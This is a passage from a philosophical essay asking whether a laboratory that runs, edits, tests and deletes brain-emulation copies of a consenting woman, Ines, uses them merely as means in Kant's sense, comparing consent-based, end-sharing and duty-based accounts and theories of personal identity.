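# Are deletable copies of a person used merely as means when they serve as research subjects?

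## Copies as research subjects and the rule against using people merely as means

A brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to think and act as that brain's owner would. Nobody has yet built one of a human being. If somebody did, a laboratory could run many copies from a single scan, alter them, test them and erase them. The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means. If each running copy is a person, an experiment that starts a hundred of them, puts them to work for an afternoon and then erases them appears to break this rule, but there are reasons to doubt that it does. The person who gave the scan agreed to it, the copies would not exist without the experiment, none of them lives longer than a few hours, and philosophers disagree about what the rule forbids.

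### What an emulation is, and why a laboratory would want copies

Software can imitate a person without emulating them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation as Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom did in 2008, in an early roadmap for the field. A simulation gives the same outputs as a brain when it gets the same inputs, whatever process produces them. An emulation produces those outputs by running the same internal causal processes as the brain, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it has none.

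To build an emulation, researchers would have to record the activity of a living brain, map its wiring down to individual synapses (the junctions between neurons), and fit a computer model to both sets of data. The mapping is done after death and destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section under a microscope.

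According to *Building Brains on a Computer*, Asimov Press' companion essay to the 2025 report, emulations are attractive because they would be as easy to manipulate as any computer model and as realistic as a nervous system. Clinicians, for instance, hope to test psychiatric treatments on emulations before trying them on patients.

Copies made from one scan would give researchers a better control for studying how a change to the brain affects the mind. If one group of people takes a drug and another takes a placebo, the groups also differ in many other ways. If the same woman takes both on different days, she has already done the test once by the second day. Copies avoid both problems because they all start from the same state, with the same memories and even the same mood. Researchers could compare a copy whose mind they have altered (an edited copy) with an unedited one, and neither would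 have seen the test before. The match is exact only at the start, because the copies begin to diverge once they run and meet different questions, or the same questions in a different order. A careful laboratory would therefore keep several unedited copies to measure how much copies differ without any edit.

The laboratory could also recover easily from failures. If an edit left a copy confused, the researchers would erase that copy and start another. Researchers would discard emulations even before the first experiment. *From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) lists among the field's ethical problems the discarding of imperfect emulations during model selection, when researchers try rival versions of a model and keep the one that works best.

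Some writers have also proposed emulation as a route to safe advanced AI, because software intelligence built directly on human brains might share human aims. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) focused on this idea. A 2026 forum memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, argues that emulation will very probably arrive too late to help.

### Where the research stands

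Researchers have complete synapse-level wiring maps only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped in such detail is about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, removed during epilepsy surgery. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it is 0.00007 per cent of the whole brain. The sample contains about 16,000 cells, and human experts had checked the tracing of 104 of them when the data were released.

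In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the full map of the fly brain to build a model with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They fitted one free parameter, the overall strength of a synapse. The model's predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, matched experiments in 91 per cent of 164 cases. The model left out most of the chemistry that modulates a living brain and treated every neuron as silent until something excites it. The map alone is not enough to determine how much these simplifications matter. According to *ApproxBrain* (2026), a wiring diagram shows which connections exist but not which neurons suffice for a given computation. The company Eon Systems has since put a fly-brain model into a simulated body, which walked, cleaned its legs and found food. Holod's *Ученый назвал возможным перенос человеческого сознания в симуляцию* (2026) reported this with the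 developers' caveat that their work does not show any transfer of the fly's experience.

Some models have as many neurons as a human brain but don't copy a particular person's brain, though a newspaper reader could easily mistake them for emulations. A group at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion simulated neurons for about five minutes of biological time, at roughly 1/120 of natural speed. The group extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, but according to Asimov Press, the scan was coarse and much of the connectivity was educated guesswork. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Scan data determine how many neurons go into each small block of tissue and how probable a connection is between one block and another. Within those limits the program draws the individual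 synapses at random, so the wiring is not that of any actual person. The program regenerates the synapses from a random seed when it needs them instead of storing them. The synapses never change, because Feng and colleagues judged the biological evidence too thin to model such change across a whole brain.

That omission matters more than the others in an experiment that lasts an afternoon. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a model with frozen synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could form no new memories. No one has run anything close to a copy that can sit through three hours of tests and recall in the second hour what happened in the first. The same memo also roughly estimates that one emulation at natural speed would occupy between 10,000 and 40,000 top-end AI chips, so a hundred at once would need one to four million.

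No human emulation exists. Asimov Press and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* both expect one within a few decades, and *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) places a functional digital twin of the human brain on a twenty-year horizon. A new Stanford project aims to build such a twin, but according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), its scientists still have five years of data to collect and its feasibility remains in question.

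The moral question therefore rests on two assumptions that present science does not establish. The first is that the copies are persons, conscious and able to reason as adults do. Zanichelli and colleagues explicitly exclude consciousness and the preservation of personality from their report, and a sceptic may well deny that any program could be conscious. If the sceptic is right, erasing a copy only erases a file, and Kant's rule does not apply. If the copies had feelings but no reason, it would be disputable whether the rule covered them. The objection applies in full only to persons, so it is fair to assume that the copies are persons and see what follows. The second assumption is that the scan does no harm. All known methods of scanning a brain in the required detail destroy it, and physical limits may rule out a non-destructive method. Assuming a harmless scan separates the question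 of what a laboratory may do to copies from the question of whether it has killed the person they came from.

### Kant's rule

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant gave several versions of what he took to be the supreme principle of morality. One of them, the Formula of Humanity, commands us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means" (translation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*). Writers on research with human subjects have often appealed to this formula.

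The word "merely" matters because people can use each other without doing anything wrong. A customer uses a waiter to get a meal, and the waiter uses the customer to get a tip. But a customer who orders a meal intending to leave without paying uses the waiter merely as a means. His conduct is much closer to Kant's example of a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, with no intention of doing so.

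Someone can be used merely as a means only if she is used at all. The philosopher Samuel Kerstein has proposed two conditions for use. I use another person if I intentionally do something to or with her to reach some end of mine, and I also intend her presence or participation to contribute to that end. A runner who enjoys a stranger's singing as she passes him benefits from it but does not use him, because she does nothing to him. An usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall from a balcony does something to the spectator, but does not use him either, because the spectator's presence contributes nothing to the rescue. On this account, a doctor who treats a patient for the patient's own good is using him, which Derek Parfit found implausible. But "using" in this sense carries no blame, so the implication is harmless.

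Philosophers disagree mainly about what turns use into mere use. Kant remarks that the lender "cannot possibly agree" to the false promiser's way of treating him and cannot himself "contain the end" of the action. Later philosophers have developed rival accounts from these brief remarks, some about consent and some about shared ends.

Kant thought the rule had no exceptions. Kantians often illustrate this with a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting the organs out of one unwilling man. She would be treating him merely as a means, and saving the five would not excuse her. Likewise, if a laboratory uses its copies merely as means, Kant would not accept that the experiment was justified because it led to a treatment for dementia. Many philosophers doubt that so strict a view is credible.

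The rule also covers how one treats oneself, since it includes the words "in your own person". Kant thought that people who kill themselves or lie treat themselves merely as means, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is hard to see how this is true of lying. So even if a copy were the same person as the original, the rule would still limit what the original could do to the copy.

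### The case of Ines

Ines reads a laboratory's plan for an experiment on working memory, which holds information such as a phone number while a person uses it. She consents to a scan, and the laboratory uses it to start 100 copies of her. It edits the working memory of 90, keeps the other 10 as controls, and begins a three-hour test of all 100. After two hours, seven copies ask to stop. The laboratory finishes the test with all 100 and then deletes them.

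Ines is the original. She and the copies share one past up to the scan, so each copy remembers reading the plan and agreeing to be scanned. After that their experiences are separate, and Ines, at home, feels nothing of what the copies go through in the second hour. Deletion means that the laboratory erases a copy's current state, so that nobody can ever run her again. The laboratory may well keep the scan, and could start a hundred-and-first copy from it tomorrow, but that copy would know nothing of the three hours. The laboratory could instead halt each copy and store her state. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the synapses of one emulation take up three to five petabytes. Storing all 100 would therefore take 300 to 500 petabytes, or a good deal less if the laboratory recorded only how each copy had come to differ from the scan. Storage would be inconvenient,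 but the experiment does not require deletion.

The laboratory does four things in this case, and they need not stand or fall together. It starts the copies, edits them, tests them and deletes them. Kerstein's two conditions already give different answers for different acts. Testing is use beyond any doubt, since the results consist of what the copies do. Editing is use as well, for the 90, because the laboratory alters them precisely so that their altered performance will tell it something. Starting is harder to classify. The laboratory starts a copy in order that her participation should serve its end, but until it has done so there is no copy for it to do anything to. (There is a related puzzle about Ines. The laboratory used her when it scanned her, and whether it goes on using her every time it runs the file is much like the question, which Kerstein's account leaves open, of whether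 a biobank uses the people whose cells it keeps.)

Deletion is the oddest of the four acts because it comes after the results are in. If the laboratory erases a copy only to free the machine, her relation to it is roughly that of the spectator to the usher, since she takes up room and her presence contributes nothing further. On Kerstein's conditions, the laboratory might not be using her at all when it deletes her. It could still be wronging her. Kant held that one can wrong a person without using her, for instance by showing her contempt, and erasing a reasoning being for the sake of disk space might be a failure to treat her as an end whether or not it is a use. One might also reply that the laboratory planned the deletion from the start, so all four acts make up a single use of the copy. But anyone who argues this has to explain why an act that adds nothing to the results belongs to the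 use that produced them.

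## The case that the copies are merely used

To show that the laboratory merely uses its copies, an objector has to say what makes use "mere". Kant discusses a borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan, and he extends his remarks to attacks on people's freedom and property. These remarks suggest that someone is merely used if they cannot share the user's end, or if they cannot consent to what the user does. Each of these two answers has several versions, and the versions lead to different conclusions about Ines's copies.

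Three of the hundred copies illustrate the differences. As soon as the staff start the willing copy, they tell her that she is a copy, what they have done to her memory, how long the test will take and that they will delete her afterward. She agrees to all of it. They tell the uninformed copy nothing. She remembers reading the plan and agreeing to the scan, believes she is Ines, and does the test cheerfully because she expects to be home for dinner. The reluctant copy, one of the seven who ask to stop, was told everything the willing copy was told and agreed to it, but after two hours she no longer wants to continue.

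### Sharing the laboratory's end

Two people share an end when both are trying to bring it about, or have chosen to try. The end that matters here is the immediate one. Someone who borrows money on a false promise to repay it may want it for cancer research, and the lender may want cancer cured just as much, but the lender still cannot share the end of taking the money and never repaying it. So it does not help the laboratory's case that Ines and all her copies want a treatment for dementia. The laboratory's immediate ends are getting three hours of answers from this copy and then deleting her.

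On Thomas Hill's reading, it is logically impossible for the lender to share the borrower's end of getting money without repaying it, because someone who hands over money without expecting it back is giving it away, not lending it. As a general test this is too weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a passer-by who means to give a certain loiterer 100 dollars, fails to recognise him when he pulls a gun, and hands over the money because of the threat. Both of them want the loiterer to have the money, so the victim can share the mugger's end, and the test implies that the mugger is not merely using him. Lina Papadaki (2016), in *Treating Others Merely as Means*, answers a similar objection about loans by arguing that a lender must want and hope for repayment as well as expect it, but this does not address the mugging. Any of the three copies could, logically, want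 the laboratory to have her answers, and even to delete her. Hill's reading therefore implies that the laboratory is not merely using any of them, but this should not reassure it much, because the test gives the same result for the mugger.

Christine Korsgaard's reading is more demanding. She holds that a person cannot share your end if your behavior prevents him from choosing whether to contribute to it. A false promise does this by hiding the end from the lender, and the laboratory does the same to a copy it does not inform. But suppose some young men, lost on a mountain without water, secretly follow a hiker who knows the way down. They could tell him but are embarrassed, so he never gets to choose whether to guide them. It seems harsh to say that they merely use him. Papadaki therefore adds that the person must have a right to make the choice. The hiker presumably has no right to decide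 who walks behind him, whereas a research subject has a strong claim to decide whether to take part in research. This condition excuses the young men but not the laboratory. The objection then depends on a prior account of what rights copies have, and it will not persuade anyone who doubts that they have any.

The last version of end-sharing is based on practical irrationality. Kant held that whoever wills an end must also will the necessary means within her power, or give up the end. It would be irrational to will an end while also willing something that defeats it. So a person cannot share a user's end if it would defeat an end of her own that she would refuse to give up, even knowing the likely effects of the user's success. A healthy man who hopes to attend his daughter's wedding cannot share a surgeon's end of removing his heart and lungs, unless he would give up the wedding to save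 the people who need the organs.

In *Treating Others Merely as Means* (2009), which Papadaki answered in an article of the same title, Kerstein objects that the end-sharing account counts ordinary competitors as wrongdoers. If two tennis players each want to win the tournament, neither can share the other's end, and each needs the other on court. Yet neither wrongs the other by playing to win. A defender can reply that both entered freely and knew that one of them would lose. But then their consent is what excuses them, and the end-sharing account is no longer separate from an account based on consent.

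This version has a strange result when applied to the copies. Every copy starts with Ines's plans for the coming month, which a deleted copy will not carry out. The willing copy is prepared to give them up. Whether the uninformed copy can share the laboratory's end depends on what she would give up if she knew, and there is unusually good evidence about that. If the laboratory made the same edit to both, she and the willing copy were identical until one of them heard the news, so she would very probably have agreed too. The laboratory would then not be merely using her, even though it has let her believe that she is going home for dinner.

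A defender might compare the copy to a sister-in-law you lie to so that your wife's birthday party stays a surprise. The sister-in-law could share your goal, and perhaps that is why the lie seems innocent. But the lie only keeps her from knowing where you were one afternoon, while the copy loses any say in whether her life ends that day.

### Possible and actual consent

Onora O'Neill holds that we merely use people when we treat them in ways to which they cannot possibly consent. On her account, people can consent only if they could prevent or change the treatment by refusing. If a repairman lies about what is wrong with your refrigerator, you cannot refuse what he is really doing because you do not know about it. If a mugger demands your money, refusing makes no difference because he will take it anyway. The uninformed copy is in the same position as the refrigerator's owner, and the reluctant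 copy is in the same position as the mugger's victim.

It is less obvious that a willing copy is merely used. This laboratory finishes the test even with copies who refuse, so her refusal would not have stopped it, unless the laboratory excuses copies who refuse at the outset and overrides only those who change their minds. If her refusal would have made no difference, she cannot consent in O'Neill's sense, however willing she is.

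Kerstein's counterexample to this account is a jogger who has collapsed in a park. She can neither agree to CPR nor refuse it, so the account implies that a passer-by who revives her merely uses her, which is absurd. One defence is to limit the account to cases in which the user himself has made consent impossible. That excludes the passer-by, but it also excludes a man who assaults a woman whom somebody else has drugged, and he surely does merely use her. O'Neill's own defence, which Samuel Kahn discusses, is that her test applies to the fundamental principle on which a person acts, not to every aspect of the act. The passer-by's principle is to help people in danger, and the jogger could agree to that. Neither defence helps the laboratory much. Its copies are awake, and the only reason they cannot refuse is that the laboratory will not listen. And if its fundamental principle is to finish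 every test whatever the subject wants, no subject can agree to that and still keep the power to refuse.

Pauline Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, doubts that agreement with a principle is enough. A job applicant may approve of an employer's principle of offering fair terms and still turn down the job. Likewise, a copy may approve of how the laboratory conducts memory research and still want to stop. Kleingeld argues that Kant meant actual consent. According to notes from lectures he gave while writing the *Groundwork*, Kant said of a hired servant, "He must also will it", and he later held that servants keep the right to end the contract.

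On Kleingeld's account, one person merely uses another if and only if (1) she uses him as a means to her ends (2) without making that use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on his consent, where (3) "consent" means his genuine, actual agreement to her using him in this particular way for this end. The second condition concerns the user's reasoning, so the other person's consent alone does not rule out mere use. Kleingeld's example is a dictator who subjects members of a people she is exterminating to dangerous medical experiments. One victim sincerely consents because he thinks the benefit to humanity outweighs his agony. Because the dictator would have used him anyway, Kleingeld concludes that she merely uses him, like the others. The laboratory's staff are not exterminating anyone, but they too would have gone ahead without the willing copy's agreement.

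This account has difficulty with the case of an unconscious patient who arrives at an emergency room with severe injuries. The doctor judges that only an experimental treatment could save him, and enrols him in a study of a new way to prevent blood loss. He has not consented, yet the doctor does not seem to wrong him. Kleingeld says that a passer-by who gives the collapsed jogger CPR in order to help her does not use her at all, because his means is the CPR. This is harder to say of a doctor who is also collecting data. Paul Formosa responds by making an exception for people who are not competent to consent.

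Kleingeld's discussion of another rescuer suggests a different reply. This rescuer roams the parks looking for people to revive because he wants to be famous. Kleingeld holds that he merely uses the jogger and that his reasoning is wrong, but that reviving her is still permissible, just as Kant's shopkeeper acts rightly in charging children the normal price even if he does so out of self-interest. By the same reasoning, the doctor may treat her patient whatever her motives. The copies in the laboratory, however, are conscious and could be asked for their consent. Kleingeld has since answered her critics in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* (2024).

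### Duties that consent does not remove

Japa Pallikkathayil describes a case that is difficult for both O'Neill and Kleingeld. You look out the window to see whether people in the street are wearing coats. You are using them to decide how to dress. They have not agreed to this and cannot stop you, but nobody would say you wrong them.

Melissa Seymour Fahmy, in *Never Merely as a Means* (online 2022, in print 2023), thinks that consent accounts go wrong here because they generalise from the false promise. A false promise breaks what she calls, following the legal theorist Victor Tadros, a consent-sensitive duty, which is one that the other person can release you from. A surgeon, for example, may cut me open if I validly agree. Other duties are consent-insensitive, and no agreement removes them. On Fahmy's account, X merely uses Y if and only if X's use of Y violates a duty of either kind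 that X owes to Y. Glancing at the pedestrians' coats breaks no duty to them, unless they have some claim to privacy in the street. The passer-by in the park does use the jogger, in Fahmy's view, since he cannot save her unless she is there, but he is doing what he owes to someone who cannot decide for herself.

For deletion, the important part of the account is her argument that consent cannot remove the duty not to kill. Tadros proposed that if it would be wrong for you to do something to yourself for the sake of a goal, it is wrong for someone else to do it to you for that goal, even with your agreement. Kant held that suicide is wrong, and Fahmy traces this to its destroying the capacity for morality that gives a person her dignity. If both claims are right, it is wrong to kill a person as a means to some optional end, whether or not she is willing. (A laboratory might protest that relieving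 dementia is not optional. But Kant's duty to help others leaves people a good deal of choice about how, and it hardly requires this experiment.)

The argument seems to rule out helping a dying patient who asks to die. Fahmy replies that Kant left open whether a man bitten by a rabid dog may kill himself before he goes mad and hurts someone. She suggests that killing may be different when a person is about to lose her reason anyway. A copy in the middle of a memory test is also about to lose her reason, but only because the laboratory is about to delete her.

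People may also object that the account gives no verdict until we know what people owe each other. Fahmy accepts this and says the same is true of coercion, because nobody can identify a wrongful threat without knowing the rights of the people involved. The objection has some force here, because what anyone owes to a copy is itself in dispute.

Fahmy has support from Kant's texts. As Kahn points out in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, Kant thought that unmarried people who have sex merely use each other even if both agree. One may well think Kant was wrong about sex, but Kahn also mentions servile people, who may consent to others' merely using them. That example is harder to dismiss, particularly when the laboratory can edit its subjects to make them servile.

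### Whether deletion is part of the use

All of these accounts apply only to someone who is being used. Deletion happens after the results are in, so the accounts cover it only if it is part of the same use as the test.

The best argument that deletion is part of the use starts from what the copy would have to agree to. Kleingeld says that a person gives genuine consent only if he knows how you plan to use him and what this will require of him. Imagine a salvage firm that hires a diver and plans from the start to leave him on the seabed once he has sent up the cargo, because bringing him up is expensive. His death adds nothing to the cargo. Still, it would be bizarre to say that the firm's use of him ended with the last crate and that abandoning him was a separate matter, because the firm was already planning on the saving when it sent him down. Similarly, the laboratory can afford a hundred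 copies only because it will not have to keep them. This argument applies to a laboratory that budgeted for deletion in advance, but not to one that intended to store its copies and deleted them a year later when its funding ran out.

Someone who rejects the argument can still appeal to the command to treat persons as ends. Kleingeld does so in the case of a man who lets someone drown, which is wrong even though he does not use that person. *The Use of the Formula of Humanity*, a reply to Kleingeld, raises a problem for this appeal. If the prohibition on using people merely as means covers only people whom we use, as she stresses, the same would hold for the command to treat people as ends, and the Formula would give us no positive duties to anyone else. A copy would then lose its protection as soon as its test ended. The paper's solution is to restrict the prohibition, but not the command,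 to people whom we use.

### The verdicts on the three copies

The table shows whether the laboratory merely uses the copy under each account, assuming that deletion is part of the use. It omits Hill's reading, under which the laboratory never merely uses the copy.

| Account | Willing copy | Uninformed copy | Reluctant copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-sharing as practical irrationality | Testing: no. Deletion: no. | Testing: probably not. Deletion: probably not. | Testing: yes, once she asks to stop. Deletion: only if she would not give up the plans it ends. |
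| Prevented choice (Korsgaard) and possible consent (O'Neill) | Both: yes, because refusing would have changed nothing. | Both: yes. | Both: yes. |
| Actual consent (Kleingeld) | Both: yes, because the laboratory would have gone ahead without her consent. | Both: yes. | Both: yes. |
| Violated duties (Fahmy) | Testing: no. Deletion: yes, if deletion is killing. | Both: yes. | Both: yes, once she asks to stop. |

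The objection is strongest for the reluctant copy's third hour of testing, which is wrong on every account in the table, even the one that is most lenient about other cases. The objection to deleting her is slightly less clear, because asking to end a test is not the same as refusing to be deleted, and stopping may only bring her deletion forward. But she agreed to testing and deletion as a single package and has withdrawn from it, so a laboratory would have to ask her again before relying on the rest of her agreement.

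In the case of the uninformed copy, only the practical-irrationality version gives the laboratory any support, and that support depends on a prediction of what she would have said if asked. The prediction may be very reliable, but most of us would still object if a hospital enrolled us in a trial without asking and justified it by saying that people like us nearly always agree.

The accounts disagree about the willing copy, even about whether the laboratory merely uses her when it tests her. For O'Neill and Kleingeld, the answer depends on what the laboratory would have done if she had refused, and its treatment of the seven copies who asked to stop shows what it would have done. On their accounts, the laboratory therefore merely uses the other 93 as well, though none of them complained. For Fahmy, the answer depends on whether the laboratory broke a duty to this copy, and it did not break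 one by testing her, because she validly agreed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a salesman who threatens to reveal that his office manager is a lesbian unless she gives him some sales leads. Nearly everyone in the office already knows, she takes the threat for a bad joke, and she gives him the leads because company policy entitles him to them. Some philosophers say that he merely uses her. Others say that his attitude is rotten but he does her no wrong. Those who take the second view should say the same about the laboratory's treatment of the willing copy, and say that it merely used just those copies whom it actually overrode or deceived.

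O'Neill's and Kleingeld's conditions for mere use give different results if the laboratory releases any copy who asks, but only because bored subjects produce poor data. Each copy can avoid being used by refusing, so O'Neill's condition is not met. But Kleingeld's condition is still met, because the laboratory treats consent as a matter of data quality and not as a moral limit. She says the same of a variant of the dictator case in which the dictator picks only consenting victims because doing so amuses her.

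A laboratory that tells every copy everything and releases any who ask, and does so on principle, does not merely use anyone on O'Neill's account or Kleingeld's. What it does is still wrong only on Fahmy's account, and only because it deletes copies. An objector who wants to rule out every experiment that ends in deletion must therefore also hold that deleting a copy kills a person and that her consent cannot make this right.

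### Emma

Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue for something close to the first of these premises without relying on Kant. They ask whether developers could align an AI system (bring its goals into line with human values) without mistreating it, if the system has interests of its own. Their main example is Emma, an imaginary emulation that a company called OpenMind builds around 2080.

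OpenMind scans the brains of thousands of volunteers and sets many of Emma's parameters to averages across them. At first she has little that anyone could call a belief or a desire. The company adjusts her by trial and error, and after computation equivalent to several million years of biological processing, her mental life resembles dreaming or psychosis. After roughly another million years' worth, she thinks coherently. OpenMind then stages situations to find out what she wants. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, alters her and tests her again. Along the way it creates and deletes a great many copies, some of which exist only long enough to solve part of a problem.

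Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma, and two of them bear directly on Ines's copies. One is wrongful creation. They give six reasons that together set OpenMind apart from ordinary parents:

- It makes Emma as an instrument, with no plan to love her or to promote her happiness for her own sake.
- It can foresee that it will harm her, mostly not for her benefit.
- Over many millennia of processing, the harms far exceed those of a typical human life.
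- It may have to create and destroy many failed versions to get one that works.
- It is a company, so creating her does not enrich its life as having a child can enrich a parent's.
- It cannot appeal to a freedom to procreate, because Emma is a danger to humanity.

Ines's laboratory shares some of these features. Its researchers start the copies as instruments, know that they will delete them, and cannot say that having them makes their own lives better. They may also erase a few copies whose edits go wrong. But three hours of memory tests are far less serious than millennia of harm, and the copies endanger nobody. Since Bradley and Saad rest their case on the six reasons taken together, the charge of wrongful creation is considerably weaker against the laboratory than against OpenMind. Wrongful creation is also a different charge from mere use, since starting a copy may not be using her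 at all.

Bradley and Saad's other charge, wrongful destruction, fits the laboratory better. They argue that, by common moral standards, destroying a person seriously wrongs her unless there are special circumstances such as self-defence. A plea of self-defence by OpenMind would be weak, because the Emmas it destroyed early on could hardly think, let alone threaten anyone, later ones posed no immediate danger, and OpenMind created whatever danger there was. They think OpenMind's most promising defence is that it treats Emma so badly that destruction is the lesser misfortune, but this does little to defend its conduct as a whole. The laboratory cannot use even this defence, because nothing in the afternoon's work makes a copy's life not worth continuing.

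Bradley and Saad appeal to common sense, rather than argue at length, for the claim that deletion is as bad for a copy as death is for a human being. They add in a note that if death is bad because of what it takes away, Emma may lose more than we do, since she could have lived indefinitely. But common-sense views about killing developed when nobody left behind a scan and ninety-nine near-duplicates, so they may not apply to her deletion.

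Bradley and Saad are also sceptical about storage. OpenMind could save backups of Emma at important moments, but that would create more of her, and it is hard to say how often it should save one or what would guarantee that nobody eventually destroyed them. They also reject the excuses that a pleasant life would make up for the harms and that OpenMind could engineer her consent.

Emma's origin limits what her case can show about Ines. Emma too descends from people who consented, since thousands of volunteers eagerly agreed to have their brains scanned for this purpose. But she was made by averaging their brains, so she doesn't share her past with any one of them. No volunteer could claim that in agreeing to the scan she was deciding on her own behalf what would later happen to Emma. Ines can at least try to claim this about her copies, because each of them remembers agreeing.

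## The view that the original's consent covers her copies

Researchers do not ask a volunteer to sign again on the morning of a study. She agreed last week, she remembers agreeing and she still means to go ahead, so they rely on what she signed. Each of Ines's copies is in much the same position when she starts. A defender of the laboratory can therefore argue as follows:

1. A competent adult may volunteer for research, and researchers who rely on her informed agreement do not merely use her.
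2. Ines gave informed agreement to the whole plan.
3. Every copy remembers giving that agreement, and starts with the values that led Ines to give it and the intention to keep to it.
4. If someone remembers giving an agreement and still has the intention behind it, the agreement is her own.
5. So every copy has agreed to the experiment, and the laboratory may rely on this until she withdraws.

Ines read the plan, but strictly speaking she agreed only to a scan. Giving a blood sample after reading about a study does not amount to agreeing to everything in the study. To test the argument fairly, suppose that her form listed the editing, the tests and the deletions, and that she agreed to them all.

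The argument then helps the laboratory most in the case of the uninformed copy. On most accounts of mere use, the laboratory wrongs her by telling her nothing, but on this view she has known the terms since before the split. The argument helps much less with the seven copies who ask to stop, because their agreement lasts only until they withdraw it. The laboratory therefore lacks their consent for the third hour unless Ines could bind them in advance.

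The claim about values and intention is only roughly true of the 90 edited copies. They keep Ines's values and remember the form, but their altered working memory may make it harder for them to keep its terms in mind while they reconsider them. A laboratory that edited its subjects' motives, for example to make them more patient, could not use the argument at all, because it would have created the intention itself.

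### Whether the copy signed the form

Whether the agreement is the copy's own depends on how she is related to the woman who signed. The theory that best supports the laboratory is branching identity, which holds that one person's consciousness can continue in several bodies or machines, provided that each inherits enough of her psychology. Its defenders start from the fact that people can survive the loss of one brain hemisphere. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy sometimes cut the main connection between the hemispheres, and in some tests the patient then behaves as though each half had a mind of its own. If a person would survive in either half alone, it is hard to see why she would not survive in that half when the other is working too.

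The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Brain Preservation and Personal Identity Part II* concludes that none of the resulting people has a better claim than the others to be the original. The Carboncopies Foundation applies the theory to harmless scans like Ines's and rejects the common assumption that the original's stream of consciousness stays in her brain while a new one begins in the machine.

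If this is right, a copy signed the form in exactly the same sense as Ines at home did. Suppose the reluctant copy asks to stop, and the laboratory telephones Ines at home, who tells the staff to carry on. She has no more authority than the copy to speak for the woman who signed.

The view also implies that Ines at home and her copy are the same person, because it treats each as the same person as the woman who signed. Yet one is making tea while the other is reciting digits. Defenders can reply that they mean continuity of consciousness, not strict identity, but then they have to explain why continuity would make the woman's agreement cover the copy.

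Another reply treats the person as a type with many instances. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* uses the distinction between types and tokens to allow for branching in questions of legal and moral responsibility. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have many instances, just as a book can have many copies. Ines's agreement might then belong to the type and so cover every instance. But after two hours seven instances refuse and 93 do not, and a defender of this reply would have to explain whether the type is still willing.

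In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, David Lewis (1983) avoids the contradiction by counting people differently. Lewis thought that a series of short-lived stages makes up a person. Two persons can share their early stages and have separate later ones, as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac before they fork. So 101 persons signed Ines's form, because they all shared the stage that signed it. Lewis held that a shared stage does the thinking for everyone it belongs to, and that it cannot want something on behalf of one of them and not another. If the same is true of agreeing, each copy agreed for herself, and no one else agreed on her behalf.

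This is the best support for the fourth step, because no agreement has to pass from one person to another. (It fits poorly with the separate argument that the copies owe their existence to the experiment, since on Lewis's account each of them was alive before it began.) But it has the strange consequence that the number of people who signed the form depends on how many copies are made later. If the staff keep the scan and start one more copy next year, then 102 persons signed the form today, so the staff can add signatories to an old document by running a program. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, complained that Lewis turns what looks like one ordinary person into two solely because of what will happen later. He compared this to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

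Parfit thought that psychological connectedness and continuity, not identity, are what matter in survival. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as those between an experience and the memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. Continuity is an overlapping chain of such links. Parfit argues that when one person divides into two, the original is neither of them, but her relation to each is as good as survival. The laboratory's argument depends on links of these kinds, because a copy remembers signing and still intends to do what she signed up for.

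The links between Ines and her copies do not entail that her agreement passes to them. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, says that a view of identity can make a moral claim more plausible without entailing it. Parfit (1993) adds that each of the resulting people is continuous with the original but not with the others. The 93 copies who carry on therefore cannot supply the agreement that the other seven have withdrawn. *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that Parfit's own definitions make the relation hold between branches as well. Even if it is right, the laboratory would gain little, because a refusal should pass between branches as easily as an agreement does.

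McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them. The respondents thought emulation was the revival method most likely to be developed first, but they were divided on whether it would really revive anyone. If the original's consent covers her copies only on one theory of identity, a laboratory that relies on that consent is taking a considerable risk with them.

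### What Ines expected

Suppose the theory is true. After the scan, 101 people remember signing the form, and 100 of them are in the laboratory. If Ines signed believing she would be home for dinner, her belief was true of only one of those 101 people.

The philosopher Adam Elga imagined a villain, Dr Evil, who learns that his enemies have made a perfect duplicate of him, with the same memories and in surroundings that look the same. They will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga argued that Dr Evil should think it as likely as not that he is the duplicate. Suppose the laboratory starts each copy in a simulation of the bed where Ines lay for her scan. Someone who wakes in that bed remembers everything Ines remembers and cannot yet tell which of them she is. By Elga's reasoning, she should put the probability that she is in the laboratory at 100 in 101, that she has an edited memory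 at 90 in 101, and that she will go home at 1 in 101.

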